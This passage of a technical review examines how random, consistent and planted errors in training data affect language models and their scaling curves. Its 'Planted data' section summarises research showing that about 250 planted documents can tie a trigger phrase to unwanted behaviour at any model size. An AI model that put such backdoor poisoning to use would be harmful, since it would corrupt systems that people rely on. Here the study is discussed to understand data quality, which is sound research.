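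The warning is based on the results for bell-curve noise, which lowered the average by 1.4 points. More than half of that drop comes from the five-class film reviews, where accuracy fell by three points, much more than the error bars. But when Ru and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, accuracy on that task was 49.6%, slightly above the clean model's 49.2%. The noise-trained model's features still contained the information, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use as well.

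The error bars also don't show how much two clean models would differ from each other, because Ru and colleagues pretrained only one model per setting. For the same reason, their finding that the noisy models had a lower loss than the clean one on text from arXiv and Wikipedia may be due to chance. At least for text classification, the table does not support the claim that random noise hurts task performance while leaving the loss almost unchanged. The table does not measure how well the models write or recall facts.

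### Wrong targets in real text

Liu and Jin also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText. They replaced each target, the token that the model had to predict, with a random token with a probability of up to 50%. For example, the target after "The capital of France is" might be "carburettor" instead of "Paris". They trained the noisy models for longer to keep the number of correct targets constant, so the run with 50% wrong targets took twice as much computation as the clean one. The model from that run had a loss of 3.59 nats on clean test data, compared with 2.87 for the clean model.

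The increase of 0.72 nats doubles perplexity from about 18 to 36, though Liu and Jin call it modest. It is about 14 times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, and it occurred despite the doubled computation. Training with 33% or 50% wrong targets also failed to converge at the normal batch size (the number of tokens processed before each parameter update). Liu and Jin had to double the batch size for 33% and multiply it by twelve for 50%.

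Liu and Jin repeated the experiment with the same amount of computation for every noise rate, and the loss at 50% rose further, to 3.65. If a share e of the targets is random, the best prediction multiplies the true next token's usual probability by 1 − e and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary. This raises the loss on clean text by −ln(1 − e), which accounts for most of the increase at every rate. The same calculation applies to the masks in Yang's experiment.

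| Wrong targets | Loss on clean text | Increase | Increase expected from hedging | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.865 | | | |
| 9% | 2.976 | 0.111 | 0.095 | 0.016 |
| 23% | 3.165 | 0.300 | 0.262 | 0.038 |
| 33% | 3.346 | 0.481 | 0.405 | 0.076 |
| 50% | 3.653 | 0.788 | 0.693 | 0.095 |

The training loss confirms that the model hedged. At 50% noise, a hedging model gives each random token a probability of about one in 100,000, which gives a loss of 11.5 nats. The average of 11.5 and 3.65 is 7.6, and Liu and Jin measured 7.60 on the noisy training data.

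In the run with doubled computation, only 0.03 of the 0.72 nats remain after subtracting the effect of hedging. The model had therefore learned almost as much about the language as the clean model, even though half of its targets were wrong. A developer who knew the noise rate could remove most of the 0.72 nats by subtracting the uniform share from each prediction and rescaling the rest. Without that correction, sampling from the model's probabilities would produce a uniformly random token about half the time, and each one would spoil the context for the tokens after it. Always choosing the most likely token would avoid most of this problem.

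Learning is easier in this experiment than it would be with a real dataset, because Liu and Jin drew new random targets every time a piece of text came up. The longest run made about 65 passes over the data, so the model saw the correct target for each token about 33 times. A mistake in a stored dataset is the same on every pass, so the model may memorise it and never see the correct version.

### A cost per document or per token

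Hedging also explains most of the tenfold difference between the two experiments. If 20% of documents are gibberish, the model only has to allow for the possibility that the next document is gibberish. An ideal learner would give every real document 80% of the probability it would otherwise get, which adds −ln(0.8) = 0.22 nats to the document's total loss. Spread over the 1,024 tokens these models read at a time, that is 0.0002 nats per token. When the targets are wrong at random places in real text, the model can't tell from the context which ones are wrong, so hedging adds 0.22 nats to the loss at every token.

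Once the effect of hedging is removed, 23% wrong targets raise the loss by about 0.04 nats, close to the 0.03 nats for 20% gibberish. Random noise interferes with learning by a similar amount in both experiments, although they differ in whether the model can detect where the noise is.

Ru and colleagues made the noise easy to tell from real text by appending it as one block, so nearly every stretch of 1,024 tokens was either all real or all random. Real errors are more varied. A web page that failed to decode may be entirely gibberish and should do little harm beyond wasting the computation spent on it. A hash code in a software changelog is surrounded by real text, but a model can recognise it after a few characters. The preceding text gives no sign of an isolated wrong word, such as one from a bad scan, so the increase in loss from these errors should be closest to −ln(1 − e) per token.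 They also damage the context for later tokens, an effect that Liu and Jin excluded by leaving the inputs intact.

### Gradient averaging

Training adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss fastest, averaged over a batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues suggested that the effects of random labels roughly cancel out in this average. Correctly labeled examples push the parameters in similar directions, so the combined push from n of them grows in proportion to n, while randomly labeled examples push in unrelated directions, so their combined push grows only in proportion to √n. The correct signal therefore stands out more clearly in larger batches, and noise in effect reduces the batch size.

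Liu and Jin measured how closely gradients align in an untrained GPT-2, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52 between correct examples and 0.001 between corrupted ones. With half of the targets wrong, the combined signal from the correct examples was 2.96 times as large as the noise in batches of four and 3.83 times as large in batches of eight. Doubling the batch size therefore raised the ratio by 29%, somewhat less than the 41% expected if it grew with the square root of the batch size.

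Noise is easy to overcome early in training, because almost any real text teaches an untrained model the same things first, such as which tokens are common. Later, correct examples probably teach less similar things, which makes the noise relatively stronger. This may be why the noisiest runs needed such large batches.

Random targets push a model towards a uniform prediction, and averaging over them does not remove this push. Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by building the average effect of the random labels into the loss function, and accuracy did not fall as the noise rate rose. The push lowers the probability of the right answer but still leaves it the most likely one. This does not affect the score of a classifier judged on its top answer, but it worsens the score of a language model judged on its probabilities.

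In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this view for classifiers. With K classes and a symmetric noise rate below (K − 1)/K (92% for the ticket sorter), certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows without limit.

The proof assumes unlimited data, and the amount needed in practice can be large. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean labels for 90% accuracy when each clean label came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The whole dataset had to grow 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000 examples. The squared factor from the proofs about lost data predicts a 21-fold increase. The two views are therefore compatible for random labels, because a classifier absorbs the noise if the dataset is large enough, and the formula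 for lost data gives a good estimate of the size needed.

Large models can absorb noise only if the errors don't consistently favor the same wrong answer. When Liu and Jin gave half of the images in each CIFAR-10 class the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 40.7%, compared with 85.4% when the wrong labels were random. The same condition applies to claims that reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards.

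### Image generators and the role of context

Liu and Jin contrast resilient language models with fragile image generators. They trained a generator on CIFAR-10 to produce an image of a requested class. When the generator's training labels were correct, a separate classifier recognised the requested class in 94.1% of the images. When half of the labels were wrong, it did so in 40.6%, although a standard measure of image quality hardly changed. Wrong labels harmed image classifiers much less. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, making half of the labels wrong lowered accuracy only from 73.8% to 71.1% for the same amount of training.

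They attribute the difference to how much information the context provides. A language model predicts one token from a long text and a classifier predicts one label from a whole image, but an image generator must produce a whole image from one label. They argue that a rich context leaves fewer possible answers, which makes the task easier to learn from noisy data.

The comparison shows less than it seems to, because the scores measure different things. A generator is scored on its samples, and one that had learned the noisy dataset perfectly would draw the requested class only half the time. The clean generator scores 94%, so the noisy one would be expected to score about 47%, and most of the fall to 40.6% comes from accurately learning wrong labels. Samples from the GPT-2 model would look equally bad. Generators are still somewhat fragile, since on a dataset with 100 classes the score fell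 from 65.2% to 17.0%, about half the score this calculation predicts. *Slight Corruption in Pre-Training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, a study of more than 50 image generators, found that a little corruption in the pairing of images with labels or captions even improved them.

Liu and Jin tested the role of context more directly by comparing English-to-German translation with news summarisation. Both models had the same architecture and 287,113 training pairs. With half of the targets wrong, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation, which has short inputs, and by 17.9% for summarisation, which has long ones. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because summarisation started from a higher loss. The absolute increases were 0.80 nats for translation and 0.61 for summarisation.

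An input's length is also a doubtful measure of how far it determines the output. An article has more acceptable summaries than a sentence has acceptable translations, and the clean models' losses of 3.39 nats for summarisation and 2.55 for translation are consistent with this. By this standard, the context is less informative in summarisation, yet summarisation was still more robust than translation.

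The errors in this experiment were also not random, because the wrong targets came from an early version of each model, which produced poor translations and summaries. Hedging would add at most 0.69 nats to an ideal learner's loss over a whole translation, because the learner could recognise a poor one as it went along. The loss actually rose by 0.80 nats per token. Most of that increase must have other causes, such as the smaller number of correct examples or the resemblance between poor translations and good ones. These runs are therefore better evidence about plausible errors than about random noise.

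### Noise and model size

The GPT-2 models in these experiments are small by current standards, so they offer little support for the claim that large models in particular absorb noise. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 5.2 billion parameters, running each configuration 20 times with the most harmful noise they had found, which was five different tokens inserted into real documents. Larger models were more likely to diverge, and depth mattered more than width. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs at a noise rate of 5%. None of the runs on clean data diverged.

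This is consistent with the stable training that Ru and colleagues observed, because noise drawn from a larger vocabulary caused fewer divergences. But it limits their argument about easily predicted noise. Five repeated tokens are much easier to predict than a random draw from the whole vocabulary, yet they caused more divergences.

Large attention scores were a warning sign of divergence. A transformer uses these scores to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, and if they grow too large, nearly all of the weight falls on a single token. With noisy data, divergence occurred in configurations whose largest scores exceeded about 1,800 early in training. The threshold was about 4,000 when the learning rate was too high, so a developer can use the scores to tell the two problems apart. Zhang and colleagues then prevented every divergence in a model with 540 million parameters by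 normalising the vectors from which the model computes the scores, a technique known as QK-layernorm. This worked even at a noise rate of 70%, at which all 20 runs had failed without it.

Even in the runs that never diverged, the loss on clean tokens rose with the noise rate, and clean data gave the best result. Zhang and colleagues report this comparison only for the model with 540 million parameters, so it is unclear whether a larger model that trains stably is harmed less by the same noise.

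## The view that plausible wrong labels do more harm than the noise rate suggests

Random errors largely cancel out, but consistent errors can teach a model a wrong rule. If annotators file a hundred login questions under passwords, a model can learn that some login questions are password questions, and more data with the same errors makes it more confident in the mistake. Liu and Jin's experiments with an image classifier showed how large the difference between random and consistent errors can be when half of the labels are wrong. Few real datasets have that many errors, so the effect of consistent errors at rates of 5% to 20% matters more.

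### When the wrong answer becomes the most common one

With two options, symmetric and confusable-pair noise are identical, and the wrong answer becomes the most common label once the noise rate τ passes 50%. With ten options, the threshold is 90% for symmetric noise but still 50% for confusable-pair noise.

In a small dataset, a wrong label can outnumber the right one by chance well before that. If 25 tickets have the same wording and the noise rate is 40%, the wrong label has a majority about 15% of the time when there are two options. With ten options and symmetric noise, each wrong label appears on about one of the 25 tickets on average, and the right label is almost always the most common.

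Less noise is needed to change the best guess for ambiguous tickets. Suppose that 60% of the tickets with a certain wording are about logins and 40% are about passwords, so the best guess is "login". If annotators label 20% of the login tickets as password tickets but make no mistakes on password tickets, the login labels fall to 48% and the password labels rise to 52%. A model that learns these labels perfectly will guess "password". In general, at a noise rate of τ, the guess changes for every ticket whose chance of being about logins is between 50% and 1/(2(1 − τ)), which is 62.5% at a noise rate of 20% and 83% at 40%. With 20% symmetric noise over ten options, the same tickets would have 49% login labels and 33% password labels, so the model would still guess "login".

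More data does not help here, because the errors have moved the boundary between the two topics. If annotators made the opposite mistake equally often, the shares would be 56% and 44% and the boundary would not move. The effective data size of 36% calculated earlier for swapped pairs depends on that balance. A developer who knew both error rates could also correct for one-way errors, but ordinary training does not correct for them.

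### A noise sweep on a ticket sorter

Khan and Misri tested both kinds of noise on Laya, a model with 395 million parameters that reads a message and a question with named options and gives each option a probability. Another language model wrote their 2,818 training rows. It wrote messages to fit a given answer, then answered each message without seeing the intended answer. Khan and Misri kept only the rows where the two answers matched. They then replaced a share of the training labels and tested each trained model on 1,065 items with unaltered labels.

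| Wrong labels added | Accuracy | Change in points | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (four runs) | 86.9% | | +6.6 |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7% | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% | −8.7 | −24.3 |
| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4% | −7.4 | −7.2 |

Confusable-pair noise at 20% did more than twice as much harm as symmetric noise at the same rate, and almost as much as symmetric noise at 40%. The change at 10% symmetric noise is too small to detect, but the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so a loss of one point is quite possible.

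Almost none of the drop in accuracy comes from the missing information. When Khan and Misri trained on a clean 75% of the rows, accuracy was 87.0%, the same as with all of them. Deleting the 20% of rows with wrong labels would therefore not have measurably lowered accuracy, while leaving them in lowered it by 3.4 or 7.4 points.

To express the damage in rows, they fitted a curve of accuracy against number of rows to the clean runs and used it to find how many clean rows would match each noisy run. The full set with 20% symmetric noise was equivalent to 1,098 clean rows, or 39% of its size. With 20% confusable-pair noise, it was equivalent to 455 clean rows, or 16%. (Interpolating between the measured points instead gives about 40% and 19%.) The squared factor from the theory of lost data predicts 49% to 61% for symmetric noise on questions with three to twelve options, and 36% for confusable-pair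 noise. Both kinds of noise did more harm than predicted, and the share for confusable-pair noise was about half the predicted one. Symmetric noise also did more harm when there were fewer rows. On half of the pool (1,413 rows), it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, to the level expected from 481 clean rows.

The gap in harm between the two kinds of noise widened as the rate approached 50%. Khan and Misri trained a much simpler classifier, based on word and character counts, on the same corrupted labels. At 20% noise, it lost 6.9 points with symmetric errors and 10.1 with confusable-pair errors. At 40%, it lost 19.5 and 35.1 points, respectively. They did not train Laya with 40% confusable-pair noise.

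Noise also affected calibration. The clean models were overconfident by 6.6 points, while every noisy model was underconfident. Some underconfidence is expected, since a model trained with one label in five wrong should rarely give any label a probability above 80%. But at 20% noise, Laya's mean confidence was about the same under both kinds of noise (71% and 72%), although its accuracy was four points lower under confusable-pair noise. Mean confidence therefore could not be used to detect the more harmful errors. The usual measure of miscalibration, which ignores the direction of the gap, was 8.9% for that model and 7.0% for the clean ones. Part of the shift to underconfidence may come from the training procedure, which adjusts the probabilities using a slice of the training rows that also contained wrong labels.

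These results are limited because all the data is synthetic, the test items come from the same generator as the training rows, and each noise level has only one run. Khan and Misri chose each option's confusable partner by looking at the clean models' mistakes on the test items, which can only exaggerate the harm. They also did not try a fixed but arbitrary partner, so their runs cannot show whether the extra harm arises because the errors agree with each other or because they are plausible.

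### Arbitrary partners, confusable partners and real mistakes

An experiment on product listings does separate agreement from plausibility. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) collected 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the online marketplace Allegro. Users had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and experts supplied the right one. The researchers then added several kinds of artificial noise to the corrected labels at the same 15% rate, and trained the same text classifier on each version.

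| Errors in 15% of the labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|
| None | 74.85% |
| Symmetric | 71.97% |
| Fixed, arbitrary partner | 71.92% |
| Neighbouring category in the catalogue | 71.77% |
| Categories that the classifier tends to confuse | 70.75% |
| The users' own mistakes | 63.71% |

Giving every error in a category the same arbitrary wrong label did as much harm as scattering the errors. This fits the calculation for ambiguous tickets, because hardly any product lies on the boundary between, for example, phone batteries and winter tyres, so moving that boundary changes few predictions. Errors between categories that the classifier confuses did more harm, but only by 1.2 points.

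The real mistakes lowered the score by 11.1 points, nearly four times as much as symmetric noise did. Rączkowska and colleagues tried nine training methods for noisy labels. None noticeably helped with the real mistakes, although some recovered more than a point under artificial noise.

The way the team built the dataset probably exaggerates this gap. They found the mislabelled products through customer complaints and staff clean-ups, and took the correctly labelled ones from the most popular items in the same categories. If the mislabelled products have stranger titles than the bestsellers, then nearly every label on a strangely titled product may be wrong, even though the average noise rate is 15%. Such products also make up about 15% of the test set. A model trained on clean labels gets three-quarters of all products right. If it does as well on these, a model that got all of them wrong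 and did no worse elsewhere would score 11 points lower, which is the loss the team measured.

Language models make similar mistakes when they label data. *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?* (2024) compared the labelling errors of GPT-3.5 with artificial noise on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel. At the same error rate, GPT-3.5's errors harmed the trained model more than the artificial noise did. Most were on questions that lay between two classes.

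### Consistent errors in text

The consistency of errors also matters when a language model learns answers from text rather than from a fixed list of labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

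Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it had partly filtered them out. When the errors followed a false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% after adjusting for the length of the solutions, so it gave the false rule's solutions about as much probability as the correct ones. The pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, which scored 49% to 51% with a false rule and 54% to 57% with random errors.

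The filtering of random errors is weaker than a simpler test suggests. When the correct solution was compared with one wrong solution at a time, the 86-million-parameter model rated the correct one more likely in 87% of pairs. But a model that copies frequencies also passes that test, because it splits the probability of an error among many possible errors, so each one is less likely than the correct solution. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper for this reason. The splitting still helps in practice, because a user sees only the answer a model writes. When each model wrote its most likely solution, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, and the one trained with a false rule solved 35.5%.

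When correct and false solutions were not equally common, models preferred the more common kind. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. A wrong answer key in reinforcement learning is a consistent error of this kind, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up.

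Some false rules did less well. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, the correct solution got 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. The problems are also artificial, and the results don't show how a production model handles a popular misconception.

### Wrong answers and misspelt questions

The harm also depends on whether the error is in the answer or the question. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of each training set of 10,000 or 20,000 examples in one of three ways. Label noise reversed the sentiment, or replaced the answer or translation with one from another example. Typographical noise altered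 a character in about 10% of input words, and grammatical noise introduced errors such as "they was" at a rate of about 15% of words.

The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, F1 for answers and BLEU for translations. F1 and BLEU measure word overlap with the reference text.

| Task and model | Clean | 20% label noise | 40% label noise | 40% typos | 40% grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
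| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Answers, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Answers, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Answers, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

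Label noise did by far the most harm, and spelling and grammar errors hardly mattered. But the amount of damage per example was very different, since an example with label noise lost its entire answer, while one with typos had about one word in ten damaged.

The sentiment and translation results for label noise fit the view that wrong labels do more harm when they agree. Sentiment has only two labels, so every mislabeled positive review gets the same wrong label, which at 40% noise is close to a majority. Accuracy fell by 9 to 37 points. The wrong translations were unrelated sentences with nothing in common, and the two larger models lost about two points or less. Question answering fits less well, because Qwen2 lost 18 points and Llama-2 lost 12 when trained on random wrong answers.

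Most of these results come from single runs, and runs vary a lot. When Li and Sen repeated the Llama-2 sentiment run with 40% label noise using three other random seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. They attribute the gain of a point or two from typos to mild regularisation (a push towards simpler solutions), but with this much variation, so small a gain is weak evidence that typos help.

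A side experiment gives better evidence that structure matters. Li and Sen flipped 40% of the sentiment labels for GPT-2, choosing either random examples or those with the most influence on the model. Accuracy was 82.3% with random flips and 75.5% with selected ones. Only the choice of examples differed, since the number of errors and the wrong label were the same. The result in the table comes from the selected flips, so it overstates the harm from random ones.

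Attention patterns differed little between the clean and noisy models. The larger differences were in the later layers, where the model's internal vectors contain most of the information about the answer. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same arrangement of examples, two clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while a clean and a noisy model scored between 0.11 and 0.42. The vectors changed even for examples on which the prediction stayed the same, so an unchanged prediction does not prove that label noise had no effect on the model. However, the similarity score does not show whether these changes do harm.

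### Low-quality text and the capacity to store facts

Text can do this kind of damage without being false. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model could store by training it on invented biographies containing facts such as a person's birth date and employer. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

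Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the useful biographies with junk that made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average, so there was nothing to gain from memorising them. The model still saw every useful fact 100 times, but it stored up to 20 times less useful information than a model trained with the same 100 exposures and no junk. Longer training recovered most of the loss. The model stored a third as much as the junk-free model after 300 exposures, and about three-quarters as much after 1,000.

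The harm depended on how hard the junk was to recognise and to learn. Junk that covered only 1,000 people, repeated endlessly, did no harm. When each useful biography began with a special marker, similar to a web address at the top of a page, the loss at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A block of gibberish is recognisable without a marker, which may be why it does so little harm.

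Ordinary web text can also keep a model from memorising facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into filtered web text. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them until they made up about 30% of the tokens. Longer training did not help below that threshold. At 20%, the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

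Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack with the items worth most for their weight. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss fastest by learning common patterns of web text, and it learns rare facts only when they would reduce the loss more than further patterns would. The threshold was lower for larger models. This competition for capacity may also explain why longer training helped against the junk biographies but not against web text. A person who appears less than once on average cannot take up much lasting space in a model, whereas web text always contains more patterns to learn.

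Repetition can also harm a model, and the harm depends on how many documents are repeated. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) devoted 10% of all training tokens to repeated documents and varied only how many documents shared that budget. A few repeats of many documents did little harm, and so, in most cases, did thousands of repeats of very few. The harm peaked in between. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens, which raised its loss to what a model trained without repetition would reach with 33% less computation. For a model a tenth of the size, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, equivalent to 19% less computation. These percentages depend on a scaling law fitted to only six runs, but the peak appeared at every model size.

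### Planted data

Planted text is the extreme case of errors that agree. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a fixed number of planted documents, which linked an unusual phrase to an unwanted behaviour. About 250 documents were enough to teach the behaviour at every size, although the largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest and the planted text made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Further training on clean data weakened the effect slowly.

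A percentage is misleading here because the clean data doesn't contain the unusual phrase. In the contexts where the phrase occurs, the noise rate is 100%, and adding ordinary text does not lower it. The same should be true of an honest mistake about an obscure subject that only a few pages mention, but it is not true of errors that many correct documents contradict. In Krestnikov's experiments, for instance, the balance between true and false solutions determined which a model preferred.

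### How close natural errors are to random

A common reply is that natural errors are closer to random than to these worst cases, and there is some evidence of this for general web text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that large models cope with irrelevant text and that the real danger is text that looks normal but is wrong, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen". To find out how common such text is, they searched web pages for the rare keywords in exam questions on four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported the correct answer. On average, 2.0 to 5.9 pages per question supported it and at most 0.23 contradicted it. Of the pages that did either, no more than 8% were wrong, far below the 50% at which a false answer would outweigh the correct one. But exam questions have settled answers, and the share of wrong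 pages may be higher for popular misconceptions.

The evidence for labels is mixed. On questions with named options, a second language model disagreed with the labels of Khan and Misri's test items in 33 cases. It chose the confusable partner in 16 of them (48%), compared with 27% expected by chance. The count drops to 11 if the contested items are not used to determine which option is the partner. So roughly half or more of the disagreements went to other options, as random errors would.

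But whether errors are random depends on which items are mislabeled as well as which wrong labels they get. Human annotators and GPT-3.5 concentrate their errors on particular items, and the losses on Allegro's listings suggest that this concentration can do more harm than a preference for a label easily confused with the correct one. Khan and Misri flipped labels without regard to the message, so neither of their noise types reproduces this concentration.

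## The view that data quality changes the scaling curve itself

If noise only raises the coefficient B of the data term, the cleaner of two datasets is better at every size, and a small experiment is enough to identify it. If noise also changes the exponent β, the ranking can reverse as the datasets grow, so the dataset that does better in a small experiment may do worse in the full-sized run. If noise raises the floor E, noisy data will never match the same amount of clean data, however large the datasets are.

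As an invented example of a reversal, suppose the data term is 200/D^0.25 for a model trained on forum posts and 600/D^0.30 for the same model trained on textbooks, with equal floors. The terms are equal when D^0.05 = 3, so the curves cross at 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, tokens. With a tenth as many tokens, the forum posts give the lower loss by 0.18 nats. At 3.5 trillion tokens, the textbooks give the lower loss by 0.04 nats, and matching them would take four times as many tokens of forum posts. If the exponents were equal, that multiple would be the same at any number of tokens.

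### Translation models with a shared exponent

The main evidence against this view comes from machine translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German models on up to 512 million sentence pairs and fitted each series of runs with

L = a·(1/D + C)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, a the coefficient, p the exponent and C a constant that reflects the model's limited capacity. While D is small, the loss falls in proportion to 1/D^p. Once D is large, it levels off at a·C^p.

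They studied noise in two ways. First they took about 750 million sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a web-crawled collection with many misaligned and mistranslated sentences, and cleaned them with each of two filters. One of these, Bicleaner, kept about 300 million pairs. The same exponent, 0.278, fitted the unfiltered data and both filtered versions, while the coefficient fell from 2.50 without a filter to 2.13 with Bicleaner.

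They then added noise to clean sentence pairs, in either the English input or the German target. They changed 10% of characters at random, deleted 15% of words and mismatched 10% of the sentence pairs. A single exponent, 0.296, again fitted both the clean and noisy data.

A shared exponent does not mean that the noise had the same effect in each case. The fitted constants give these losses:

| Training data | 1 million pairs | 10 million | 256 million |
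|---|---|---|---|
| Web pairs, unfiltered | 2.52 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Web pairs, filtered with Bicleaner | 2.17 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Clean pairs | 2.01 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Clean pairs, noise added to the input | 2.27 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Clean pairs, noise added to the target | 3.01 | 2.15 | 1.99 |

The increase in loss from leaving the web data unfiltered disappears as the dataset grows. The increase from noisy inputs halves, from 0.26 to 0.13 nats, and then stops falling. Noisy targets raise the loss by 1.0 to 1.1 nats at every size, almost exactly as a higher floor would. Because the formula has no separate floor term, a constant increase shows up as changes in a and C.

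Hedging probably explains much of that increase. When 10% of characters are altered, 59% of five-letter words are left intact, so hedging adds about 0.5 nats for each such word in clean text. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a similar combination in theory, where added noise both increases the variance of what a model learns and raises the lowest loss it can reach.

The ParaCrawl result also shows that a higher-quality dataset can be the wrong choice even when the exponents are equal. While data is the limiting factor, matching the Bicleaner-filtered pairs takes (2.50/2.13)^(1/0.278), or about 1.8, times as many unfiltered pairs. But the filter discarded 60% of the collection, so the pairs it kept are only as useful as about 71% of the original pool. Filtering therefore helps a developer who can train on only a few million pairs, but not one who can train on the whole pool.

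It is harder to say how close the exponents are to being equal. Bansal and colleagues fitted each group of curves with a single shared exponent, and the fit was good. But they also estimated that random variation of 2% in the loss would give a fitted exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. A real difference of 0.02 could therefore go unnoticed, and it would change the data term by about 15% over a thousandfold increase in data.

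Noise from back-translation did lower the exponent. In back-translation, developers have a model translate real German sentences into English, which gives cheap training pairs with a machine-made input and a correct target. The exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19, and random variation is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Using a bigger model for the back-translation improved the coefficient but not the exponent.

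The errors in back-translated text depend on the sentence. Bansal and colleagues point out that a translation model that has never seen text about animals will make systematic mistakes in sentences about them. The lower exponent therefore fits the evidence on consistent errors. But machine-translated English also differs from human English in style, so errors may not be the only reason for the lower exponent.

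### Twenty-three versions of a web crawl

The broadest evidence that data quality changes the whole scaling curve comes from Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made 14 of these by filtering out offensive pages, boilerplate or duplicates, or by sorting pages by sentence length or PageRank, a score based on links. For the other nine, they used a language model to rewrite pages as polished articles, question-and-answer pairs or textbook chapters, and mixed some of the rewrites with the original text.

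The researchers trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 200 billion tokens. They never repeated text within a training run, and they fitted the Chinchilla law separately to each dataset. To compare the datasets fairly, they measured loss on outside collections such as books, patents and medical abstracts.

All five constants changed from one dataset to the next. Among the filtered datasets, α ranged from about 0.34 to 0.43 and β from 0.18 to 0.25. More filtering did not consistently raise or lower them. For example, α rose when the team removed offensive pages, fell when they removed boilerplate and pages with low PageRank, and rose again after deduplication. The fitted curves often crossed, so the best dataset depended on the scale and on whether compute, data or model size was the constraint.

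The exponents also determine how a developer should divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Minimising the Chinchilla formula for a fixed budget C gives

best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and best D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

For the team's original web text, the powers are 0.48 for parameters and 0.52 for tokens, so the two should grow at almost the same rate. After the team removed offensive pages, the powers are 0.30 and 0.70, so most of any extra compute should go into more data. At the compute used to train Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens), the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

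That number makes the difference look larger than it is. With a fixed budget, a model 13.5 times smaller can train on 13.5 times as many tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters changes by 13.5 squared, or 182. Loss also changes slowly near the best allocation. Under the 2022 constants, a model 13 times smaller than Chinchilla, trained on 13 times as much text, would have a loss only 0.03 nats higher.

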